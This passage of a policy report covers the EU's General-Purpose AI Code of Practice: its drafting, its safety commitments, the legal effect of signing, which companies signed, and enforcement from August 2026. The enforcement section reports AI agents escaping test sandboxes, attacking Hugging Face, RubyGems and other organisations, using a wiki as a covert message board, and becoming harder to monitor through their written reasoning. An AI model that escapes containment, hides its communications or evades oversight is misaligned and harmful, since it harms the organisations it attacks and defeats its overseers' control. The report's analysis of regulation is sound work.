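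Competition also makes sharing harder. Utilities could share their best operating procedures because they were not competing for customers or technology. Companies now designing new kinds of reactor are more like AI developers, since they have private investors and designs to protect, and they have been slow to join INPO. Of nine companies in a federal pilot programme for new reactors, only one was in INPO's programme for suppliers in April 2026, according to Camacho. An adviser to one of the others said it was too early to commit to INPO's framework. INPO has been negotiating confidentiality agreements with some newcomers, and in July 2026 TerraPower became the first advanced-reactor company to join as a member. Antitrust law also limits how far competitors can agree to punish one another.

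The largest difference between nuclear power and AI may be measurement. INPO can compare emergency shutdowns, equipment failures and power output across stations that do much the same thing, and it can use more than 40 years of records to see which small problems tend to come before large ones. AI developers have no agreed equivalent, and they replace their models within months, while an INPO training accreditation lasts six years. AI has one advantage, because testers can run thousands of dangerous scenarios on a copy of a model, which nobody can do with a working reactor. But they don't yet know how well the results predict what happens in use.

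Legislators could create some of the missing conditions. Reddy's essay presents nuclear insurance as a model for AI. A law that made each developer pay towards damage caused by another would give them all a reason to inspect their rivals. It would also penalise careful companies for accidents they could not prevent, unless they could inspect each other's laboratories. Nuclear utilities gave that access to people on loan from other utilities, but AI developers that guard their training methods as trade secrets would probably accept inspection only by a neutral body.

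## The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice: what signing commits a company to

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks developers of the most capable AI models to show their safety work to a regulator, not to one another. The code explains how companies can meet duties they already have under the EU's AI Act, so a company that refuses to sign must still meet them. Signing affects how the company shows that it complies and what the regulator looks at first.

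### Articles 53, 55 and 56

The AI Act applies to any provider that places a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. Article 53 requires the provider to:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these companies;
- tell companies that build products on the model what it can and can't do;
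- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

Open-source models are exempt from the first two duties unless they pose a systemic risk, which is a risk of large-scale harm from the most capable models. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Article 55 also requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and reduce their systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure.

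These duties are broad. Article 55, for example, requires an "adequate" level of cybersecurity without specifying which attackers a company should be able to keep out. Article 56 therefore tells the AI Office to encourage codes of practice that fill in the detail. Companies can rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until Europe's standards organisations publish official technical standards. A company that follows a standard will have a presumption of conformity, meaning the authorities assume it complies unless they find otherwise.

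### How the code was drafted

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts, mostly academics, to chair the working groups and write the text, whereas the GDPR and Australian law leave drafting to industry associations. Partnership on AI, a non-profit that took part, reports in *Shaping the EU AI Act's Code of Practice* that nearly 1,000 stakeholders contributed. Developers commented on drafts and attended separate workshops with the chairs.

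Work on the code began in September 2024. The chairs published drafts in November, December and March 2025, and the Commission published the final code on 10 July 2025. That was about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May, but the process took less than a year, whereas the first EU-wide GDPR code took three years. A second deadline in Article 56 helped, because the Commission could have written common rules itself if the code had not been ready by 2 August 2025.

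The code became shorter during drafting. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) attached performance indicators to its measures, and the third draft dropped most of them. The number of commitments fell from 18 in the third draft to 12 in the final code, partly because the chairs merged some, so the drop is weak evidence that the code became less strict.

Early drafts also required every developer of a top model to assess the risk of large-scale discrimination. The third draft moved it to a list of further risks for companies to consider, and the final code treats it the same way. In March 2025 several members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission that narrowing the law through a code was dangerous and undemocratic. The chairs had a legal argument for the change, because the Act defines systemic risk as specific to the capabilities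 of the most advanced models, and much weaker models can discriminate too.

Other critics thought the drafters had conceded too much. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued that the separate workshops gave large developers privileged access. The Future Society, an AI governance non-profit, said the final code had been weakened and objected that the AI Office would receive key information only after a model was on sale. Authors' and publishers' groups said the copyright chapter failed to protect them.

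Meta and Musk's xAI, by contrast, accused the drafters of overreach, Meta in the code as a whole and xAI in the copyright chapter.

*Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared the code's third draft with the public documents of more than a dozen AI companies. For most of the safety measures, it found relevant passages in the documents of at least five companies. This makes it harder to argue that the measures go beyond what any developer could reasonably do. It also suggests that the code may change less than supporters hope, although the documents show what companies have promised, which may differ from what they do.

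### Transparency and copyright

Oliver and Bommasani's transparency chapter in the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits a signatory to fill in a standard form about each model, give the relevant parts to the AI Office or to companies building on the model, and keep the information accurate and secure. The form includes the model's size, the origin of its training data and the energy used in training. The chapter does not cover the public summary of training content, for which the Commission issued a separate template.

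The copyright chapter commits signatories to writing, updating and carrying out a copyright policy. When they collect training material from the web, they must not get around paywalls or use sites that courts or authorities have recognised as persistent copyright infringers. They must obey machine-readable instructions not to copy a site, take steps to stop their models from reproducing protected works, and give rightsholders a contact for complaints. Following these measures helps a company show that it has the policy Article 53 requires, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, but does not protect it from a copyright lawsuit.

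### One risk through the safety and security chapter

The third chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out ten commitments that apply only to the few companies whose models pose systemic risk. To see how the commitments fit together, suppose a developer is preparing to release a model that is unusually good at finding flaws in software.

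The company first needs a safety and security framework that describes how it manages systemic risks. The framework divides each risk into tiers, mainly by what the model can do, and describes the safeguards for each tier. It also estimates when the company's models will pass the highest tier they have reached so far. The company must finish the framework at least two weeks before release and give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approving it.

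**Identifying the risk.** The code requires every signatory to assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, for instance to public health or fundamental rights, and write scenarios for each risk they identify. For cyber offence, one scenario might be a criminal gang using the model to attack hospital computer systems.

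**Testing.** The company then tests the model with methods that are at least state of the art. The testers must try as hard as a real attacker would to get dangerous help out of the model, and must reduce the chance that the model deliberately underperforms. The code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations. The company uses the results to estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, either as a number or as a word such as "moderate".

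To decide whether a risk is acceptable, the company applies a threshold that it set itself. The code requires measurable risk tiers, including at least one above the level the model has reached. The company must also justify its criteria and add a safety margin. But the code doesn't specify how capable a model must be, or how likely a disaster must be, before the risk becomes unacceptable.

Two companies can both follow the code and reach different decisions from the same test result. Suppose a model breaks into a well-defended test network in 15% of attempts. A company that sets its critical tier at 10% must add safeguards or hold the model back. Another sets the tier at 30% and subtracts a ten-point margin, so its effective limit is 20% and it can release the model as it is.

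Letting companies set their own thresholds is defensible. Researchers have not agreed on which test results predict real harm, and a number that officials fixed in 2025 would probably be obsolete by now. Companies also have limited room to choose convenient thresholds, because the AI Office sees their reasoning and can compare it with other developers' practices, and each change to the framework needs a written explanation. Still, the same companies lose money if a release is delayed. If several of them choose lenient thresholds, comparing them won't reveal the problem.

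**Outside evaluation.** Independent evaluators must also test the model unless it is no riskier than an earlier model that counts as safe. The company is also exempt if it searched early for evaluators, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, and couldn't appoint anyone qualified. It must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

Evaluators must not depend on the developer financially or otherwise, though the code doesn't forbid the developer from paying them. The developer must give them computing power, information and time. After release, it must give an adequate number of outside researchers free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards. It normally can't delay publication of the researchers' findings by more than 30 business days.

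The developer must send the AI Office a model report by the time the model goes on the market. The report explains why the developer considers the risks acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. It includes the test results, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and any available reports by outside evaluators. If the office considers the developer to be acting in good faith, the developer can send a shorter version first and the rest up to 15 business days later.

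The AI Office doesn't approve the model before release, so The Future Society's complaint about timing is accurate, although the office already has the framework by then. The company must normally update the report for its most capable models every six months. The public may see only a summary, which the company publishes only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk.

**Incidents.** The deadlines for a first report run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

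| Harm | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

If the gang in the example permanently shut down a regional power grid, the developer would have two days to report it. It would then send an update at least every four weeks, and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

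The company must also protect the model from theft, at least by insiders and by criminal groups of roughly ten experienced professionals with a budget of up to €1 million and several months to work. Insiders include AI models that might copy themselves out of the company's systems. The duty does not apply to a model less capable than one anyone can already download.

The company must also assign responsibility for systemic risk to named parts of its organisation, and the executive who monitors the risk can't also run research or product development. In October 2026, more than a year after the first companies signed, the European Commission was still working out how to interpret this commitment and which parts companies should carry out first (*Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, 2026).

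### Who checks

There is no accredited monitoring body between a signatory and the AI Office. Outside evaluators test the model but do not certify that the company follows the code. They do not need official accreditation, and the company chooses them but must explain its choice.

This arrangement avoided the accreditation delays that held up GDPR codes. A shortage of AI evaluators can't block the code or any single release. But if the AI Office doesn't read a report carefully, nobody else is obliged to. The 2026 omnibus requires the EU to give the office "adequate resources" but doesn't name a figure. The office could not use its enforcement powers until 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information that month, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

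### The legal effect of signing

On 1 August 2025 the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the EU's governments, confirmed that the code was adequate. The Commission found that the code's twelve commitments covered the duties in Articles 53 and 55, according to Digital Policy Alert, so providers can rely on the code to show that they comply. The confirmation did not turn the code into law or bind anyone who had not signed.

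It did not create a presumption of conformity either. The code states that following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act, and the omnibus confirms that codes of practice "do not grant a presumption of conformity". Descriptions of the code often get this wrong. For example, CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, wrote that regulators would assume a company following the code complied with the Act.

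Signatories get more predictable supervision. In *AI Office invites providers to sign the GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), the European Commission promises to focus enforcement on whether they follow the code. The AI Office also promised that, during the first year, it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Signatories discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce chaired by the AI Office.

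| | Signatory | Company outside the code |
|---|---|---|
| Duties under the Act | Articles 53 and 55, as applicable | The same |
| How it shows compliance | By following the code | By "alternative adequate means" |
| Main subject of supervision | Whether it follows the code | Whether its own measures are good enough |
| Setting a fine | The Commission must take its commitments into account | No commitments to take into account |

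Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines for providers, a company that hasn't signed the code should report its measures to the AI Office and explain how they meet the Act, for example by comparing them one by one with the code's. It may also receive more requests for information and for access to its models, since the office will know less about how the company works. A non-signatory may therefore have to study the code almost as closely as a signatory does.

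Under Article 101 of the AI Act, the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for breaking the Act, giving false information, or refusing access to a model. Breaking the code is not an offence in itself, but it would be strong evidence that the company had not met the corresponding duty under the Act. The Commission must take a company's commitments under the code into account when setting a fine, but the Act does not specify how much they should reduce it. A company that knowingly left out a safeguard it had promised would be unlikely to get a reduction.

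### What the 2026 omnibus changed

As first adopted, Article 56 let the Commission formally approve a code and "give it a general validity within the Union" (quoted in MediaLaws, *The GPAI Code of Practice, a long journey not over yet*). The Commission never used this power for the AI code. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) removed it on the grounds that codes have too little legal effect to need formal approval. It also made the Commission responsible for judging whether a code is adequate, a task the AI Office and the Board had previously shared. The Commission must still take the Board's opinion into account.

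The Commission kept the more important power, to issue common rules that bind every provider if it finds a code inadequate. It has already found this code adequate, so it would first have to admit that the code was no longer good enough. The omnibus gives it occasions to reconsider by requiring it to monitor regularly whether the code is achieving its objectives. Australian law, by contrast, sets out the steps for replacing a code that the regulator has already registered.

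A company deciding whether to sign therefore has less to fear than the Australian industry associations did. Common rules would probably resemble the code, and they would apply to companies whether or not they had signed.

### Who signed and who refused

The first list of signatories, on 1 August 2025, had 26 companies, including Amazon, Google, IBM, Microsoft and OpenAI (Kroet, 2025). According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the list had 28 companies by April 2026 but only 21 by September, after eight were removed and one was added. None of the eight was a major developer, and names such as Lawise and Cyber Institute suggest small firms that may not have been providing a general-purpose model. The Commission gave no reasons for the removals.

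Which companies signed matters more than how many. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed all three chapters. Together with xAI, they are probably most of the signatories for which the safety chapter matters. Participation is far more common among these companies than GDPR code membership is among businesses that handle personal data.

xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must prove in some other way that it meets the transparency and copyright duties. A company can thus leave out whole chapters. That gives it less room to pick and choose than the disinformation code does, where platforms drop single measures.

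Meta is the only large American developer to have publicly refused the whole code. Joel Kaplan, its head of global affairs, wrote in July 2025 that the code created legal uncertainty and contained measures that went far beyond the AI Act. He also cited a letter from more than 40 European companies asking the EU to postpone the rules.

The statement did not name the measures, but the argument has some basis. Article 55 requires developers to test their models against attack, and the Act's recitals allow them to use either internal or outside testers "as appropriate", whereas the code normally requires outside testers. The usual reply is that the code is voluntary, so a company that finds a measure excessive can do something else and explain why it is enough. That reply is weaker if the AI Office then judges the alternative against the code, as the Commission's advice to compare measures one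 by one suggests it will.

No Chinese developer is on the list of signatories. DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot must still meet the Act's obligations for models they place on the EU market. Their absence matters more as European companies use more Chinese models. Siemens, for example, has been building Alibaba's Qwen models into its product software.

### The code on AI-generated content

Chinese model developers also stayed out of a second code, on labelling AI-generated content, which has many more signatories. Article 50 of the Act requires providers to mark what their systems generate so that software can recognise it as AI-generated, and companies that use AI to make deepfakes to disclose that they did so. These rules began to apply on 2 August 2026, although systems already on the market had four more months to add the marking.

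About 190 organisations had signed by then, according to Huxiu's *欧盟的“有条件需要”* (2026), a commentary on a Chinese business news site. Lenovo was the only Chinese company it named among them. According to the commentary, signing could bring Chinese developers into conflict with China's limits on sending advanced models abroad, while staying out could mean higher compliance costs in Europe and no say in its rules.

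The content code has 190 signatories, about nine times as many as the general-purpose code, but far more organisations could sign it because Article 50 covers companies that use AI systems as well as those that make them. The difference in signatories is therefore a poor measure of the codes' relative appeal. Both codes have the same maximum fine behind them, and neither gives a presumption of conformity.

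Meta's choice is more revealing because it signed the content code but not the general-purpose one, though both offer much the same legal benefit. The content code covers marking images and text, a fairly well-defined technical task that many companies were already doing some of. The general-purpose code requires a developer to explain to a regulator why its best model is safe enough to sell.

### The company's sum

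Suppose, as in the calculation at the start of this report, that a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, so its maximum fine is 3% of that, or €600 million. If the chance of such a fine is 5% a year, the expected cost is €30 million a year. If signing cuts that chance by a fifth, to 4%, it saves the company an expected €6 million a year.

A company deciding whether to sign should compare the saving in expected fines with the extra cost of following the code, not the whole cost of compliance, because a company that refuses must also test and secure its models and report incidents. Suppose a developer could meet the Act in its own way for €30 million a year, plus €3 million to document its alternative and answer additional questions, while following the code would cost €36 million. Signing then costs €3 million more and saves €6 million in expected fines, so the company should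 sign. If following the code cost €45 million, the extra €12 million would outweigh the saving and the company should not sign. This helps explain why companies that already had safety frameworks signed readily, since most of their extra cost was paperwork.

These figures are all invented, and the €6 million saving is probably too high because regulators rarely impose the maximum fine. With a fine of €60 million at the same odds, signing would save only €600,000 a year. The 20% is also uncertain, and might be negative for a careless company, since a signatory gives the AI Office a detailed list of promises to check.

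Meta's turnover was about $200 billion in 2025, so its maximum fine would be about $6 billion. At the same odds, signing would be worth about $60 million a year to it. Meta still refused to sign. It may have thought the chance of a large fine was much lower than 5%, or that signing would do little to reduce it. It may also have considered factors this estimate omits, such as the chance that a public refusal would help persuade the EU to loosen its rules.

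## Enforcing the AI code since August 2026

For a year after companies signed the EU's AI code, the AI Office could ask them for information but could not make them answer. Their duties under the AI Act applied from 2 August 2025, but the power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. By early December, the European Commission, which acts through the office, had sent formal questions to more than 30 companies. It was also reportedly preparing its first two investigations, both of companies that had signed all three chapters of the code.

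### The new powers

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) explains that the Commission's powers are meant to escalate. The Commission normally begins by asking for documents. If these are insufficient, or if its panel of independent scientists sends an alert about a systemic risk, it can evaluate the model and then order changes.

| Article of the AI Act | What the Commission can do | Announced use by early December 2026 |
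|---|---|---|
| 91 | Demand documents and information | More than 30 companies in August, then OpenAI and Anthropic about their incidents |
| 92 | Test a model or appoint experts to test it, with access to its source code if needed | None |
| 93 | Order a company to comply or reduce a risk, and restrict, withdraw or recall a model | None |
| 101 | Fine a company up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

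*The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can fine a company just for refusing an information request. The Commission can also hold a "structured dialogue" with the company before it tests a model or orders changes. If the company offers commitments that deal with a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. TikTok ended a case over its advertising archive in much the same way under the Digital Services Act (DSA).

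Under Article 111, providers of models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025, such as OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama 3.1, have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The extra time matters little for the most capable of these models, because developers have since replaced them, but it matters for older open models that businesses still run.

### The first requests, 24 August 2026

Three weeks after gaining its powers, the AI Office sent letters headed "Simple request for information". According to Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers in the EU, the requests were not so simple. MLex reported that the recipients were in the United States, Europe and Asia.

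Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, described the questions in an interview for Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*. The safety questions covered how developers stop people or AI systems from stealing a model, how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with outsiders' safety recommendations, and how they monitor a model's use after release. Mätzler adds that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties under Article 55.

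The office also asked more than 30 companies about copyright. It chose companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored its informal questions. Euractiv had earlier found that many developers' summaries were missing or lacked detail. Publishing a summary is one of the few duties that outsiders can check using public information, yet a year after it took effect many companies had done little to comply. Some may have had a lawful reason, since older models have until 2027 to comply.

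If a company doesn't reply, the Commission can send a second request, and ignoring that one can lead to a fine.

The office has also opened ways for other people to give it information. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes a form for complaints about AI systems the office supervises, a secure channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers, and a channel for companies that build products on someone else's model. The whistleblower channel is probably the most useful for enforcing the code, because an employee may know that managers chose a risk threshold to suit a release date, which no document sent to the office would reveal.

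The Scientific Panel, whose alerts can lead to an evaluation, has 60 independent members and had first met by the time enforcement began. The office also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as its lead scientific adviser.

### Incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped a confined test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, the model-sharing platform. Anthropic then said its Claude model had also reached the internet during testing and attacked three organisations. The code requires signatories to assess these risks, loss of control and cyber offence.

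By 31 July, two days before its powers began, the Commission was already talking to both companies, according to Foo, in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. More incidents came to light in September. The German site KIberblick has a chronology by Cornelißen (2026), in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*:

- On 5 September OpenAI confirmed that its agents had used a German-language wiki as a message board.
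- On 7 September the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had sent it a report on the incident.
- On 11 September researchers published details of an attack by OpenAI agents in May on RubyGems, a library of shared code.

That day, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said providers should "get their house in order" and that the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" in extreme cases. He had already spoken of "many losses of control recently", according to The Star's *EU probing OpenAI agents' takeover of German site* (2026).

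The code's reporting deadlines, 15 days at the longest, are among its most precise commitments, so it matters when OpenAI reported the wiki. Cornelißen cites reporting that OpenAI's leadership knew about the wiki weeks before the company confirmed it. Regnier would not say when the report arrived. If the incident was serious enough for the deadlines to apply, and OpenAI waited weeks to report it, the company missed a deadline it had promised to meet.

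In October the Commission sent both companies formal questions about the incidents. It had judged the documents they volunteered insufficient, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a summary of a Euronews report. The Commission asked how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessments and safety practices, according to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk.

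The Commission also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. Developers watch for misconduct partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. If that reasoning becomes unreadable, or stops reflecting what the model does, they lose one of their main ways of noticing an escape. A safety framework that relies on such monitoring could then be out of date even though its text is the same.

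Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

### Whether the Act covers a test that goes wrong

Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) discusses whether the AI Act covers models that escape during testing. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers disagree. Article 2 exempts research, testing and development that take place before a model goes on the market. Both companies' models escaped during tests, so the companies can argue that the Act did not apply.

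The Commission can point to Article 55, which requires providers to assess systemic risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. The exemption in Article 2 also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act uses that phrase for planned trials outside a laboratory, so it fits an accidental escape poorly.

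Whether the exemption applies may depend largely on which models escaped. It naturally fits a prototype that nobody outside the company has used, but is much harder to apply to a new version of a model already on sale, whose provider has continuing duties under Article 55.

The dispute affects the code because the code has no penalties of its own. If the exemption covers everything that happens before release, a company could ignore the code's advice on containing a model during testing without risking a fine. The risk of escape is likely greatest during those tests, when developers push a new model to its limits and often remove its safeguards.

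The companies could also object that both disclosed breaches happened before the Commission could impose fines. The duties already applied, but the power to fine began only on 2 August 2026. The Commission would have a stronger case against failures that continued after that date, such as an outdated risk assessment or an incomplete answer to its questions.

### Signatories and refusers

The Commission promised to trust signatories more and told other companies to expect more requests for information. Christoph suggested in May that the Commission could begin by asking every signatory to show how it was meeting its commitments, which would have provided a baseline. Instead, the Commission sent safety questions to only some providers in August. Virkkunen said this was because it had already been in close dialogue with the others.

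Signing the code probably helped companies get into that dialogue. The European Commission says in its FAQ that the AI Office has held "technical compliance dialogues" with providers of the most advanced models since 2025, and that most of these providers have signed the code. The recipients of the August letters are not public, but they outnumber the companies that have ever signed the code, so some must be non-signatories. The Commission's statements about how it chose them suggest that it was looking for companies that had not been talking to it.

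Any advantage OpenAI and Anthropic had was short-lived. By 12 October, seven weeks after the first letters, Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) had reported that the Commission wanted answers from both. Meta refused to sign the code, and MLex also lists it among the companies whose models were involved in hacking incidents, but no report names it as having received similar questions. Meta may have received an August letter, and its incident may have been less serious. Still, there is no public evidence that a company that refused to sign has had a harder time than a signatory.

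This could even discourage signatories from reporting incidents promptly, because a report gives the office something specific to ask about, and companies that say little attract fewer such questions. The office can correct this only by questioning those companies at least as hard.

Signatories do learn earlier how the office interprets the code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) reports that, at a taskforce meeting in July 2026, the office said analysing how people use a model can be part of the monitoring the code requires after release. The taskforce also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses, which let a company consider releasing a riskier model if a competitor has already released an unsafe one. The office said companies could invoke these clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and proper procedures.

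Without that interpretation, one careless release could loosen several companies' limits at once. So far it is only guidance given in a meeting, and no company has publicly tested it.

### What companies did before the code

Most of the leading developers had written safety frameworks before the code existed. Anthropic published its first in September 2023, OpenAI in December 2023 and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Meta published one in February 2025, five months before it refused to sign the code. Stelling and colleagues found that company documents already covered most of the code's safety measures. The existence of a framework is therefore poor evidence that the code changed anything.

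*OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* (Daws, 2026) reports that, just before enforcement began, OpenAI published an account of how its practices match the code. The account helps readers find the relevant policies, but it is the company's description of itself.

In 2023 and 2024, 16 companies made earlier AI safety commitments to the White House, which were voluntary and had no legal force. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored each company on what it had publicly disclosed about eight commitments. The average score was 52%, and OpenAI's was the highest at 83%. On protecting model weights, the files someone would need to steal a model, the average was only 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

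A low score could mean that a company did nothing, or that it did the work but didn't publish it. The second is likely for security, since companies avoid describing their defences. The code partly solves this problem by requiring companies to send their security plans to the AI Office, where thieves can't read them. Some of the office's first questions were about protection against theft.

The same secrecy makes the code hard for outsiders to assess. Researchers who repeated Wang and colleagues' exercise with the code would mostly be scoring published summaries. Like the early scores for the disinformation code, their results would show which companies explain themselves well, but not which keep their commitments.

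The clearest change in companies' conduct is that they now report incidents to a public authority. OpenAI notified the EU of the Hugging Face attack under the AI Act, according to Euractiv, and later reported the wiki incident. The White House commitments did not include a duty to report. The change is mainly due to Article 55 of the Act, which requires the reports, while the code sets the deadlines and lists what to include.

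Another change is harder to attribute. In late May 2026 Commission officials planned to visit Anthropic in San Francisco to ask for access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, according to Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026). By 10 September the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, was testing Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, Cornelißen reports. The Commission hasn't announced any use of its formal power to demand access, so the companies may have agreed because they knew it could do so, or because they wanted European defenders to be prepared.

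### Staff, testers and money

The AI Office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. Virkkunen gave a slightly higher number when a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules. She counted more than 40 staff in the office's AI safety unit, most of them with technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and more than 140 in the whole office (Agence Europe, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*).

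Pour Demain, a policy non-profit, considers the planned staff and budget inadequate. According to Christoph, it wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030, more than four times the evaluation unit's 36. MLex's *EU’s AI Office seeks over 50 staff to support centralized operations* reports that the office plans to hire 53 more people, but some of them will run a scheme in which companies try out AI systems under supervision. Even if all 53 joined the evaluation unit, it would have 89 people, just over half of what Pour Demain recommends. The 2026 omnibus has also given the office other work, such as supervising AI systems built into the largest online platforms.

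As an invented example, suppose seven developers each release four models a year, and checking one model report takes 12 person-weeks. At 44 working weeks a year, checking all 28 reports would occupy about eight people out of 36.

Repeating the companies' tests would take far more. With one evaluation for each of the four risks that every signatory must assess, the code's suggested four weeks per evaluation and three testers on each, the work would come to

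28 models × 4 risks × 4 weeks × 3 testers = 1,344 person-weeks

or about 31 people. Checking the reports and repeating the tests would therefore need 39 people, which is more than the whole unit, and nobody would be left to investigate incidents. But the office doesn't have to repeat everything. Repeating a quarter of the evaluations, chosen at random, would take about eight people, and a developer that couldn't predict which results the office would check would have a reason to report all of them accurately.

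The office would still have to find the testers. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* (2025) reports that staff must be EU citizens and that an informal wish to balance nationalities slows hiring further. It puts the office's budget at €46.5 million, compared with £100 million for Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models but cannot issue fines. The office can also draw on members of the Scientific Panel and ENISA's testers, though the panel's members have other jobs.

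By October, even the Commission's political allies were criticising the pace and resources of enforcement, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*. Virkkunen responded publicly that autumn that the EU would keep enforcing its rules, and she called for closer cooperation among national AI safety organisations. Her staff figures show that the office has real expertise, but not that it has enough people to check what companies tell it.

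### The case that the code already binds

The Commission has advised companies that haven't signed the code, such as Meta, to compare their own measures with it. Until official technical standards exist, the code is the most detailed public description of what the Commission considers adequate. On this view, it hardly matters that signing is voluntary, because every developer has to measure itself against the code.

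The claims that companies make about themselves also have legal consequences. A misleading reply to a formal request can bring the maximum fine, which Christoph estimates would exceed €9 billion for Alphabet. A signatory also gives the AI Office a written framework containing the limits it has set for itself, and the office has that document as evidence if the company breaks them. This arrangement resembles Ayres and Braithwaite's enforced self-regulation, except that the AI Office doesn't approve the company's rules beforehand.

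Supporters can also point to the speed of enforcement, as the Commission sent its first requests within three weeks. If it opens formal investigations in December, it will have taken about four months, the same time it took to open its first DSA case after that law began to apply to the largest platforms in August 2023. One regulator handles every developer, so companies can't exploit differences between national authorities, as they can under the GDPR. Christoph argues that platforms took the DSA more seriously once the Commission began asking detailed questions, well before it fined anyone.

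The power to order a model off the EU market may matter more than the fines. A developer can treat a fine as a business expense, but if its model were withdrawn, its customers there would move to competitors and might not return.

### The case that it stays symbolic

Critics can reply that a company can follow the code fully and still release the model it already planned to release. The company decides which test result would be unacceptable, runs most of the tests, chooses the outside evaluators and writes the report. An open letter to EU leaders in November, summarised by Uuk in newsletter #115, says that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. Its signatories, who include Pour Demain, The Future Society and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, want the EU to be able to verify claims such as those about test results and the computing power used in training.

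Two of the three conditions that Edelman linked to symbolic compliance are present. The law is ambiguous, and nobody has an agreed measure of whether a model has become safer. (The third, an intermediary between the law and the conduct, is mostly absent, because companies report directly to the office.)

The summer's incidents also fit this reading. Both companies had signed the safety chapter a year earlier, and their models still broke out of tests and attacked other organisations. But the incidents are limited evidence, because nearly all the leading developers have signed, so there are few non-signatories to compare them with. Nobody knows how many escapes there would have been without the code. A company that looks for incidents and discloses them will also appear worse than one that doesn't.

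A stronger objection is that enforcement is slow. The Commission took two years to fine X after opening its DSA case. At that pace, an investigation opened in December 2026 would end in a fine around December 2028, by which time the developer would have replaced the model several times. A fine that distant may do little to deter a developer that wants to release a model before its competitors.

The Commission also has political reasons to be cautious. Most of the models it supervises are American, and President Trump has dismissed existential risks from AI as a "hoax". Enforcement is likely to add to existing tension between Brussels and American companies, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). European businesses also rely on these models, so a recall would hurt them as well. Recall is the Commission's strongest power,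 but it will do little to change developers' decisions if they believe the Commission will never use it.

So far the evidence of American pressure is indirect. Washington has openly resisted international AI rules, but nothing public shows that it delayed or softened any particular decision under the AI Act. Uuk also reports that EU officials see a better chance of an international agreement since Democrats won both houses of Congress in November.

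### What would decide between the two readings

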